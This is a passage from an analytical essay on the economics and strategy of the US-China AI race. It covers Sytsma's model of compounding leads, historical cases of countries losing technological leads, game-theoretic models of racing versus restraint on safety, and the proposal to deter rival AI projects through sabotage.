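The gaps are logarithms, so 0 means equality, 0.69 is a twofold lead and 4.6 is a hundredfold lead. Each year they change as follows:

change in *x* = φ + λx × *x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

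change in *z* = ξ + ρ × *x* + λz × *z* − τ × (*z* − *h*, if *z* is larger)

change in *h* = ψ + μ × *y* + λh × *h*

In the first equation, β is how much the leader's technology improves through learning from use. The equation uses the smaller of the two gaps because the leader can't learn from AI it has no hardware to run. In the second, ρ is how much deployment increases with better technology, and τ is how strongly a hardware shortage limits it. In the third, *y* is the gap in income and μ is how much of it the leader turns into extra hardware. The terms φ, ξ and ψ are head starts, which last for 3 to 24 months and then fade.

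Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks when nothing else acts on it. If λx is −0.14, the technology gap shrinks by about 14% a year as knowledge spreads, and half of it is gone in about five years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.14). If λx is positive, the technology gap grows by itself because better AI helps build better AI.

The income gap depends on how quickly investment responds. If it responds at once, *y* equals *x* + *z*, or *x* + *h* when hardware is scarce. If it responds slowly, only 70% of that gap appears at first, and the rest follows as the leader builds up capital. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment can delay a runaway lead but can't prevent one.

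Suppose hardware is plentiful and the gaps in technology and deployment both shrink on their own. A lead still compounds if

βρ > λx × λz.

Better technology increases deployment, and more deployment improves technology, so βρ is the strength of the whole loop. The right-hand side is the product of the rates at which the two gaps would shrink without that feedback. If both gaps have a five-year half-life, each rate is about 0.14 per year and the product is about 0.02. The lead would then compound even if β and ρ were only 0.15 each.

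When hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy more AI without buying more computing capacity, so the loop runs through income. Better technology raises income, income pays for hardware, and the AI running on that hardware helps to improve the technology. A lead now compounds if

βμ > λx × (λh + μ).

Sytsma gives settings for several imagined futures. The table works out three of them for scarce hardware.

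| Case | λx and λh | β | μ | βμ | λx × (λh + μ) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Closes |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.015 | Closes |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Diverges |

In the flywheel case, the gaps eventually double every four and a half years. Because the gaps are logarithms, a twofold lead becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold. In the "stable gap" case, the lead closes slowly, with the gaps eventually halving about every 32 years. That case also depends on hardware staying scarce. With plentiful hardware and Sytsma's ρ of 0.4, βρ is 0.08, compared with 0.0225, and the lead compounds. A shortage of chips can therefore protect the follower, unless the leader invests enough to overcome it.

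Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to extra spending on AI infrastructure of between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year, and the flywheel case uses the top of that range. If μ is 0.02, roughly matching the 2% of GDP that the four American companies planned to spend, βμ falls to 0.018 and the other side rises to 0.036, so the lead closes. With the other settings unchanged, the lead starts to widen once spending passes about 3.6% of GDP. American spending could reach that level within a few years, but the flywheel case also assumes very strong learning from use, which nobody has measured.

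### Four thousand runs

Sytsma didn't know the true values of most of these numbers, so he drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. In about 21% of the runs, the lead was of the kind that closes. In about 51%, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, which requires its economy to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year. In the other 28% or so, the lead was growing, but the leader's income was only about 30% higher on average after 20 years, so a "diverging" lead can still be modest.

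A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. The share of runs that reached the hundredfold gap rose from 39% with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62% with a 24-month head start and fast investment. The share of leads that closed stayed at 20 to 24% throughout, because the head start affects how far apart the countries get, not whether the system is stable.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96%, had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx). Hardware bought with the leader's extra income drove the gap in 80 of the others, and the loop between deployment and learning drove it in the remaining two. Sytsma's shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

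These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Because 62.5% of that range is positive, about 2,500 runs assumed self-reinforcing technology from the start. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. A reader who thinks self-reinforcement is less likely can give the self-reinforcing runs less weight.

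| Chance that technology reinforces itself | Share of runs with a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |
| 100% | 78% |

The ranges for β and ρ also make divergence more likely. Sytsma sampled both uniformly from 0 to 1 because there was no evidence to narrow them. With plentiful hardware and five-year half-lives, about 90% of the sampled pairs make a lead compound.

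The top of the range for λx comes from a calculation that the 2026 measurements can update. Sytsma supposed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a gap after the follower had copied what it could. With software normally improving at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, that gives

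0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which he rounded down to 0.5. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic would give about 0.18, and the lower estimate of 1.4 would give 0.07. Both are positive, but they assume that only the leader has the faster research, whereas Chinese laboratories use AI too.

The calculation also measures the wrong quantity. It gives the gap's growth per year, while λx should measure how much that growth increases as the gap gets larger. The two are equal only when *x* is 1, which means the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. If the speed-up stayed at two, the gap would widen by the same amount every year, however large it became. For λx to be positive, a larger lead has to produce a larger difference in research speed. METR's evidence of continuing acceleration makes this plausible for the leader, but doesn't show that the follower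 fails to accelerate as well.

Sytsma acknowledges the model's limits and presents its results as an exploration of what could happen, without forecasting when AGI will arrive or who will build it first. The model assumes that AI replaces human labour perfectly, although he shows that a decisive advantage is still possible without this assumption. It also assumes that the economy produces a single good and that the strength of each force never changes, and it combines chips, data centres and electricity into one number for hardware. It leaves out allies, trade in AI services and accidents in which a country loses control of its systems.

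The assumption that decay rates are constant may matter most. If distillation helps a follower more when it is further behind, λx should become more negative as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that such catch-up would turn some runaway leads into very large but limited ones.

### If the follower responds late

Sytsma also tested two responses the follower could make once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to expand. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of allied and third-country markets. He applied each to runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap. The table shows how often the strongest version of each prevented that gap.

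| Response | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial usually fails against self-reinforcing technology because it doesn't remove the cause of the widening gap. The strongest version of denial lowers λx by 0.06, so a value of 0.30 becomes 0.24 and the gap still grows by itself. Where denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years. Without self-reinforcement, the same measures can push the system back below the threshold at which a lead compounds. However, the 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs and depends on how much Sytsma assumed each measure would achieve.

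Acting earlier helps the follower. When it began strong denial while the gap was still small, it prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes with self-reinforcing technology. The tests of late action are close to a worst case, because a government that waited until its rival's income was five times its own would have ignored years of warnings.

### If the United States is the follower

The model's equations work the same way if China is ahead, though most American discussions of it would put the United States ahead. If technology reinforces itself, a United States that fell behind would have to respond within a few years, before its income had visibly suffered. If technology does not reinforce itself, the United States would have longer, and restrictions on hardware could still work quite late.

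Those restrictions work only if the follower controls something the leader needs. The United States and its allies could use export controls to help regain the lead if China led in models but still depended on their chips, but the controls would be much less useful if China had overtaken them by learning to make its own.

The United States could also become the follower while it still had the best models. Sytsma argues that China's capacity for large-scale deployment and construction could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on frontier models, and that export controls may therefore be "necessary but not sufficient". Suppose American AI is better by 0.2 on the model's logarithmic scale, or about 22%, but China's advantage in deployment is 0.3, or about 35%. China is then ahead by 0.1 overall. With plentiful hardware and the flywheel settings, that gap grows, and China takes the lead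 in technology after about eleven months.

By the same calculation, if the United States fell behind by 0.2 in technology but was ahead by 0.3 in deployment, it would regain the technology lead after eleven months. The flywheel settings are extreme, so recovery would probably take longer in practice, and with weak feedback China's lead might fade without the United States moving ahead. But a country that loses only its lead in models keeps the hardware and customers that could help it recover. With its present advantage in compute, the United States would also be better placed to catch up than China is now. It could distil Chinese models if China sold access to them, download any that China published, and run far more experiments. Its position would be much worse if it had lost its lead in compute and deployment first, because every feedback loop in the model would then favour China.

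## What did it cost countries to lose earlier technological leads?

No country has yet lost a lead in frontier AI, so evidence about the effects of such a loss must come from other technologies. Those effects are hard to isolate because a country that falls behind usually has other troubles at the same time, such as wars, debts or a rival with far more land and people. They also depend on the kind of lead lost. Britain kept getting richer after it lost first place in industry. The United States never regained its earlier safety after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, even though it kept the larger nuclear arsenal for decades.

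### Britain's industrial lead

British factories were the first to use steam power and machinery on a large scale, and the government tried to keep the knowledge in Britain. Skilled mechanics could not legally leave until 1825, and manufacturers could not legally export textile machinery until 1843, according to Macmillan's *Agents of Industrialization*. Many workers left anyway. Using Board of Trade records, Jeremy (1977) found in *Damming the Flood* that the bans became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce.

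Britain stayed ahead for decades after the bans ended. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* puts Britain's share of world manufacturing at 4.3% in 1800 and 22.9% in 1880. By 1900, after Britain had led in industry for roughly a century, the United States had overtaken it, with a share of 23.6% to Britain's 18.5%.

The next table gives industrial output per person, with Britain in 1900 set at 100. The figures come from Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, which warns that they are far from perfect.

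| Country | 1750 | 1830 | 1880 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 10 | 25 | 87 | 115 |
| United States | 4 | 14 | 38 | 126 |
| Germany | 8 | 9 | 25 | 85 |
| China | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| India | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Britain produced about a third more per person in 1913 than in 1880, even though the United States overtook it during that period. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, finds that British income per person rose almost sevenfold between 1870 and 2018. Meanwhile, Britain fell from second place in the world to seventeenth, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Government Must Continue to Reject Previous Labour Policies*.

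Broadberry's estimates of American output per worker, as a percentage of the British figure, suggest that little of that relative decline came from losing the industrial lead.

| Sector | 1870 | 1910 | 1950 | 1990 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 154 | 193 | 244 | 163 | 166 |
| Services | 86 | 107 | 141 | 130 | 125 |
| Whole economy | 90 | 118 | 167 | 133 | 128 |

American industrial workers were already 54% more productive than British ones in 1870. Britain was ahead overall because only 22% of its workers were in farming, where output per worker was low, compared with half of Americans. Between 1870 and 1990, American productivity relative to Britain's rose by 6% in industry, 51% in services and 48% overall. Americans gained mostly by moving out of farming and running their services better. Broadberry cautions, however, that productivity averages don't capture the failure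 of manufacturers that close and are replaced by imports.

Britain's economic decline also had causes unrelated to falling behind in technology. American mass production relied on cheap fuel and raw materials, which Britain lacked. Even in 1938–39, Ford's British factories paid 50% more for steel than its American ones, according to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of the British economy* (2022). The same article cites the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey's calculation that perfect investment decisions would have raised British income by only 7.3% between 1870 and 1913. *Forging Ahead and Falling Behind* (Crafts, 1998) also points to natural resources, and to kinds of learning that stay where the industry is. Between the world wars, tariffs and price-fixing protected inefficient British firms.

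The gap between the British and American economies grew from 18% in 1910 to 67% in 1950, then shrank to 28% by 2007. Once Britain was behind, it could borrow American methods, and its firms faced stronger competition after it joined the European Economic Community in 1973. According to the Economics Observatory, some historians think Britain was almost bound to lose its lead eventually, because technological leadership never lasts long.

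Britain's influence did not recover in the same way. In 1956 the United States forced it to abandon an attack on Egypt by refusing to support the pound. Two world wars had used up much of Britain's foreign wealth, so losing its industrial lead only partly explains its loss of influence. Britain was also lucky that the country that overtook it, the United States, was usually an ally. The British worried far more about Germany catching up, although its industrial output per person was still well below Britain's in 1913, and the two countries had spent the previous decade in a naval arms race.

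### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested one 49 months later, on 29 August 1949 (National Security Archive, *Newly Declassified Documents Trace Beginnings of Superpower Nuclear Arms Race*, 2019), ending the US monopoly.

Washington expected the American nuclear monopoly to last about twice as long as it did. According to a history published by the CIA, the agency's forecasts became more precise but less accurate. In 1946 its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought the most probable date was mid-1953 and the earliest possible was mid-1950, and they repeated this forecast five days before the Soviet test. The National Security Archive attributes the error to tight Soviet security and to analysts who were so focused on Moscow's broad intentions that they neglected its nuclear work.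 Soviet spies had also obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb.

The US monopoly on nuclear weapons brought surprisingly few identifiable benefits. While it lasted, communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. One reason is that the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum post, argues instead that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be a decisive strategic advantage, though a two-year lead probably wouldn't. It estimates that by 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100, killing with atomic bombs cost about a tenth as much as killing with firebombs. If so, the monopoly ended just as it was becoming useful, and a fifth year would have been worth far more than the first.

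After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and a government review that spring called for a huge military build-up. Defence spending roughly tripled by 1953. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, accounts for much of that increase, so nobody can say how much of it was due to the Soviet bomb.

The Soviet Union caught up faster on the hydrogen bomb than it had on the atomic bomb. Its first thermonuclear test, in August 1953, came nine months after the American one, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Nine months somewhat understates the gap, because the 1953 device had a weaker design. The Soviet Union did not test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955, three years after the American test, but that was still a shorter gap than for the atomic bomb.

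The harm to the United States from losing its nuclear monopoly grew for decades. In 1949 the Soviet Union had tested one device and could hardly have delivered a bomb to an American city. By the late 1960s it could have destroyed most American cities, even though the United States had more warheads until the 1970s. But the monopoly would have ended eventually whatever Washington did. If spies brought the Soviet bomb forward by two years, better security would only have delayed the danger by those two years.

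### What a long lead bought in 1991

The Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's example of a 20-to-30-year lead, shows the value of a military lead while a country still holds it. About 150 Americans died in battle. The war cost some $61 billion, and allied governments paid most of it. Technology only partly explains the outcome. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly, and that advanced weapons let the coalition exploit those mistakes to severe effect.

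The benefit also had limits. Saddam Hussein stayed in power after the 1991 war. When American forces returned in 2003, they defeated his army within weeks but then spent years fighting insurgents, against whom better tanks and aircraft helped much less. Using the lead in 1991 also gave China a reason to catch up, and its generals studied the war and rebuilt their forces in response.

### Memory chips

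Intel introduced the first commercially successful DRAM, the standard type of computer memory chip, in 1970. American firms led the market for about a decade, but Japanese firms overtook them in the early 1980s and held about three-quarters of it by 1986. Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985 and lost $173 million the following year. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that the American policy establishment feared Japan's dominance in semiconductors and consumer electronics would make it the world's leading economic power.

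American chipmakers lost ground partly because Japanese factories made fewer faulty chips. But a strong dollar also made American exports expensive until 1985, and then a worldwide slump in chip sales hurt all chipmakers. Computer buyers gained from the competition because memory became cheaper.

The American chip industry recovered within a decade, mainly by making products other than DRAM. One company's DRAM chip can usually replace another's, so customers choose on price. A microprocessor is harder to replace because software is written for a particular processor family. Intel concentrated on processors and became the world's largest chip company in 1992. American firms regained the largest share of the overall chip market in 1993.

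Japan also lost its lead in DRAM, which passed to South Korea's Samsung in the early 1990s. Elpida, the last large Japanese producer, went bankrupt in 2012 and was bought by Micron, one of the few American companies that had stayed in the business. For the United States, the cost of losing its lead in memory chips therefore peaked early and then fell. Some of that cost has returned because AI chips need large amounts of very fast memory, and two South Korean companies make most of it.

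### Telecommunications equipment

In 1999 the largest maker of telephone network equipment was Lucent, formerly the manufacturing arm of America's AT&T. Canada's Nortel was also among the largest. Huawei, which Ren Zhengfei founded in Shenzhen in 1987 as a small reseller of telephone switches, overtook Sweden's Ericsson in 2012 to become the world's largest supplier.

Huawei gets too much of the blame for the decline of the North American companies. Lucent lost about $16 billion in its 2001 financial year, after the dot-com collapse ruined telephone companies that had bought its equipment with loans from Lucent. Huawei's foreign orders did not exceed its Chinese ones until 2005. Lucent merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, and Nortel went bankrupt in 2009. Huawei's low prices, and the cheap credit Chinese state banks gave its customers, hurt the surviving European companies much more.

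The United States no longer has a large maker of mobile network equipment and buys it mainly from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. Yet American firms such as Apple, Google and Qualcomm earned much of the profit from the mobile internet that ran on foreign equipment.

The security costs rose with time, because removing installed Huawei equipment costs far more than refusing a contract. Congress first gave its replacement programme $1.9 billion, less than half of what it eventually had to provide. In 2020 Britain told its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and ministers expected their restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Both countries spent this money because they distrusted the Chinese government. If Sweden's Ericsson had won the market, Americans would still have lost the industry but would not have needed to replace any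 equipment.

### Ding's diffusion thesis

Many scholars have held that a country becomes the leading power by dominating invention in a few new industries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues instead that leadership depends on how widely a country spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* compares the first theory to a sprint and Ding's to a marathon. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have many uses and make other technologies more productive. To spread one, a country needs a broad base of ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant inventors.

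Ding's main evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because its mechanics' institutes and trade associations spread mechanical skills across many industries. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely, and its productivity grew more. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors, while American firms adopted computers throughout the economy, which contributed to the productivity boom of the 1990s. Ding also tests the theory statistically by comparing software engineering skills and computer use in a larger group of countries.

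Ding's critics replied in a roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). David Kang gives a simpler explanation than Ding's, that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's income per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total GDP 71%. Japan had just under half as many people, so 85% per person implies a total of about 40%, and the two figures can't be on the same basis. The 71% fits market exchange rates, at which the very strong yen of the mid-1990s inflated Japan's GDP. Kang's objection is therefore stronger than Ding allows, and Japan is weaker evidence for Ding's theory. China has four times the American population, so the same limit doesn't apply to it.

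Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, since nobody knows in advance which technologies will prove general. Ding points to a method that counts how many patent fields use a technology's vocabulary. Drezner also notes that if general-purpose technologies take decades to raise productivity, a country may lose its position long before its leaders notice. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask which institutions can be identified in advance as good at spreading technology. They also ask whether AI might be an exception, because it replaces workers. If AI could install itself and train its users, a country would need fewer engineers to spread it, and the advantage Ding describes would shrink.

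Ding's theory is based on only three revolutions and concerns economic power over decades. It doesn't explain the nuclear case, where a single working device changed the balance of power. It fits the chip and telecoms cases well, since the United States lost both industries but still gained more than any other country from the technologies they supplied. Ding also argues that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, and that it would hurt itself by keeping out Chinese students who add to its supply of engineers.

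### The Great Divergence

The White House Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence, historian Kenneth Pomeranz's name for the way industrial countries pulled away from the rest of the world. China and South Asia produced 57% of the world's manufactures in 1750 and 8% in 1900, by Macmillan's figures. Europe's growth alone would have reduced their share, but output per person also fell by more than half in both China and India.

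Countries that missed the Industrial Revolution fell much further behind than Britain did when it lost its lead. In 1913 Britain's industrial output per person was 9% below that of the United States, while China's was 97% below Britain's. The difference came from adopting industrial technology. In 1830 Germany and China were both far behind Britain, at 9 and 6 on an index of industrial output per person, compared with Britain's 25. Germany then built factories and reached 85 by 1913, while China fell to 3. Colonial rule in India, and foreign attacks and civil war in China, did much of the harm, though European technology had made some of this possible. The historian Daniel Headrick, whom Pruet and colleagues cite, showed how steamships and quinine extended the reach of European armies.

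The Council's parallel therefore describes the danger to countries that don't adopt AI. A United States whose models were a few months behind would be in Germany's position as long as it could still use good AI and build its own, and closer to China's only if it couldn't.

### Where AI may differ

British bans on emigration and machine exports failed for some of the same reasons that limits on AI only partly work today: skilled people move, buyers get round the rules, and rivals learn from the finished product. But copying is now much faster. Britain's lead lasted about a century, the American lead in memory chips about ten years, and the American nuclear monopoly four years. The lead in AI models is three to eight months. A Chinese mill owner in 1850 would have had to import machines and train a workforce, whereas a company with enough chips can download an open model in hours. The chips,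 however, spread slowly, much as the old machinery did.

Fast copying should make any single loss of a lead less harmful, because the country that falls behind can catch up sooner, but it also leaves less time to notice the loss. Britain's relative decline was visible for decades before it did serious harm. The CIA's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb was wrong by nearly four years, almost as long as the American monopoly lasted. An error of only a few months about Chinese AI would be as large relative to the US lead.

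The other possible difference is that AI may improve itself. Earlier technologies did this to some extent. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and machine tools made parts for better machine tools. Sytsma observes that commanding leads have nevertheless always eroded, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors. Each improvement needed human inventors, whom other countries could train or hire. If AI does the inventing, a country with better AI might also have more inventors, which would make the history of older technologies a weaker guide.

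The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that officials and experts often compare the possible arrival of superintelligence with the American nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union ended that monopoly quickly, but a country that fell behind in self-improving AI might find it harder to catch up. Soviet scientists had to match a fixed design, and once they had a working bomb it stayed dangerous however much the Americans improved theirs. Self-improving AI models would keep getting better, so a country that had only matched last year's model might have little protection.

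## Can defending a lead cost more than losing it?

The amount worth spending or risking to keep the US lead in AI depends on both the cost of losing it and how much a defensive measure lowers the chance of losing it. A measure is worth at most the product of the two. On the Goldman Sachs estimate, a six-month lag would cost up to $112 billion a year, so a measure that cut the chance of such a lag from 30% to 20% would be worth up to about $11 billion a year.

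Some measures also create new dangers. Suppose that speeding up AI development raises the chance of a disaster, such as a war or an AI system that people can't control, and that the disaster would be 100 times as bad as losing the lead. Raising the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points would then cancel out the benefit of cutting the chance of losing the lead by ten percentage points.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that the United States could race and still lose, and that racing could start a war or leave nobody in control of the AI. Racing also costs money and reduces trade, and these losses are easier to estimate than the three risks.

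### Money and trade

An extra 1% of GDP a year, about $320 billion, spent by the government on keeping a six-month lead would be nearly three times what Goldman Sachs's estimate implies the lag would cost. That spending makes sense only if AI is worth far more than the estimate assumes, or if losing the lead would do military or permanent harm. Most of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 isn't a cost of defending the lead, because they expect to earn it back from customers.

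Export controls cost American chipmakers sales in China. But while chips are scarce, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, can sell many of them to other customers. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, that chips sold to China are chips Americans can't use. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing capacity as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Nvidia could sell its advanced chips to China, the ratio would fall to about two.

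By Greenblatt's formula for research speed, a tenfold advantage in compute makes research 2.8 times as fast, and a twofold advantage makes it 1.4 times as fast. If the projections are right, the export controls protect a large part of the American lead for a modest loss of revenue. They also give China more reason to make its own chips, though Alexander thinks it would do that anyway. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

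### RAND's model of the race

The harm from neglecting safety is harder to estimate. Testing takes time, so a developer that skips it can release a model sooner. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to increase secrecy and to make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. Opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already argue that rules would let competitors catch up.

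Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use game theory to work out when two countries would give in to this pressure. In their model, each country chooses between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by giving up some safety work. The countries choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. The outcome depends on four numbers:

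- *A*, the value of coming first
- *B*, the value of coming second, since the second country can still adopt the technology
- *x*, the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when its rival accelerates, which is below 50%
- *c*, the cost of the extra danger, which each country bears in full if either accelerates.

If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first.

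| What happens | A country's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* |
| Only its rival accelerates | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 1 − *x*. Its expected gain is (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), and its loss is *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate, and each ends up worse off by *c* than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller than *c*, neither country wants to accelerate first, but each would still follow if the other did. Mutual restraint and racing are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the countries trust each other to hold back.

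Suppose that coming second is worth 20, the extra danger subtracts 10, and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 30% chance of coming first. If coming first is worth 60, the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff listed first.

| | China keeps to baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps to baseline | 40, 40 | 22, 38 |
| US accelerates | 38, 22 | 30, 30 |

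If both countries are holding back, either one would lower its own payoff from 40 to 38 by accelerating. Now suppose that coming first is worth 100 and nothing else changes.

| | China keeps to baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps to baseline | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| US accelerates | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Each country now gains 6 by accelerating alone, so both accelerate and each gets 50, although each would get 60 if both held back. Restraint stops being stable once the prize for coming first exceeds 70.

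Even with the smaller prize, the United States would benefit from holding back only if it were more than 80% sure that China was doing the same. Abraham and colleagues therefore want each country to have reliable ways to check what the other is doing.

In this model, the prospect of a worse disaster makes a country less willing to accelerate first but doesn't affect its decision to follow, because the full danger arises as soon as one country accelerates. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a country never waits, however large the expected harm, because waiting in its model doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a more destructive war raises the gain an attacker would need to justify a first strike.

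Both results weaken if two careless projects are more dangerous than one. If a second racer added another 10 to the harm, a country in the first example would get 20 by following its rival and 22 by holding back, so it would hold back, though with the larger prize it would still race.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries meanwhile earn returns from the AI they already have. If the prize is 100 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable when it earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, it has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when AGI is further away, but it still has to earn more than accelerating in the meantime. In today's market, a country would probably earn more by releasing better models sooner.

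If the model is right, believing that the prize is large can itself be harmful, and RAND's crisis exercises provide some evidence for this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which participants advised an imaginary president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, and then that an American company claimed to have built it. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

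### Is China racing?

In RAND's model, both countries see the same prize, but China may in fact see a smaller one. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says most reports agree that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

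Official policy is consistent with that. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets, including the use of AI devices and agents across more than 70% of the market by 2027. A month earlier, Premier Li Qiang had proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". Under this strategy, China would accept models one or two years behind American ones for about a decade while it learned to make its own chips, and would use those models more widely in factories, robots and drones.

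Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who concludes that people and companies linked to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. This may be an overstatement. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence. A government that was racing in secret would also have good reason to talk about cooperation.

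In RAND's game, one country's belief in a large prize is enough to start a race. Suppose Americans think coming first is worth 100 and the Chinese think it is worth 60. The United States then accelerates whatever China does. China would rather hold back, but once the United States accelerates, China gets 30 by following and only 22 by holding back. The United States would also do worse if it held back because it wrongly thought China was holding back, getting 34 instead of 50.

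The two governments may get a chance to compare their views. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that expected to lose the race might attack the leader's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a proposal on this possibility. It argues that no great power can safely let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it controlled the superintelligence and would endanger everyone if it lost control.

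Each country would therefore threaten to disable any project that looked like a bid for dominance. It could start with covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

In RAND's game, the threat of sabotage could make restraint stable again. With the prize at 100, suppose a country that accelerated alone had a 40% chance of suffering sabotage that reduced its payoff by 20. Its expected payoff would fall from 66 to 58, below the 60 it gets if both countries hold back. But the threat wouldn't end a race that had already begun. If both countries were racing and faced the same risk of sabotage, each would have an expected payoff of 42, more than the 34 it would get by holding back alone.

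Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's progress to choose the right moment to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack could also prevent it. Each government would watch the other anxiously and might start a war by misreading what it saw.

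Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They do name a threshold, a large number of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They say that most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, so rivals would have time to act. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response but have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

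Recent evidence makes the threshold look hard to use. AI already accounts for most of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, while people still direct the work. A foreign intelligence agency would struggle to tell when the work no longer depended on them.

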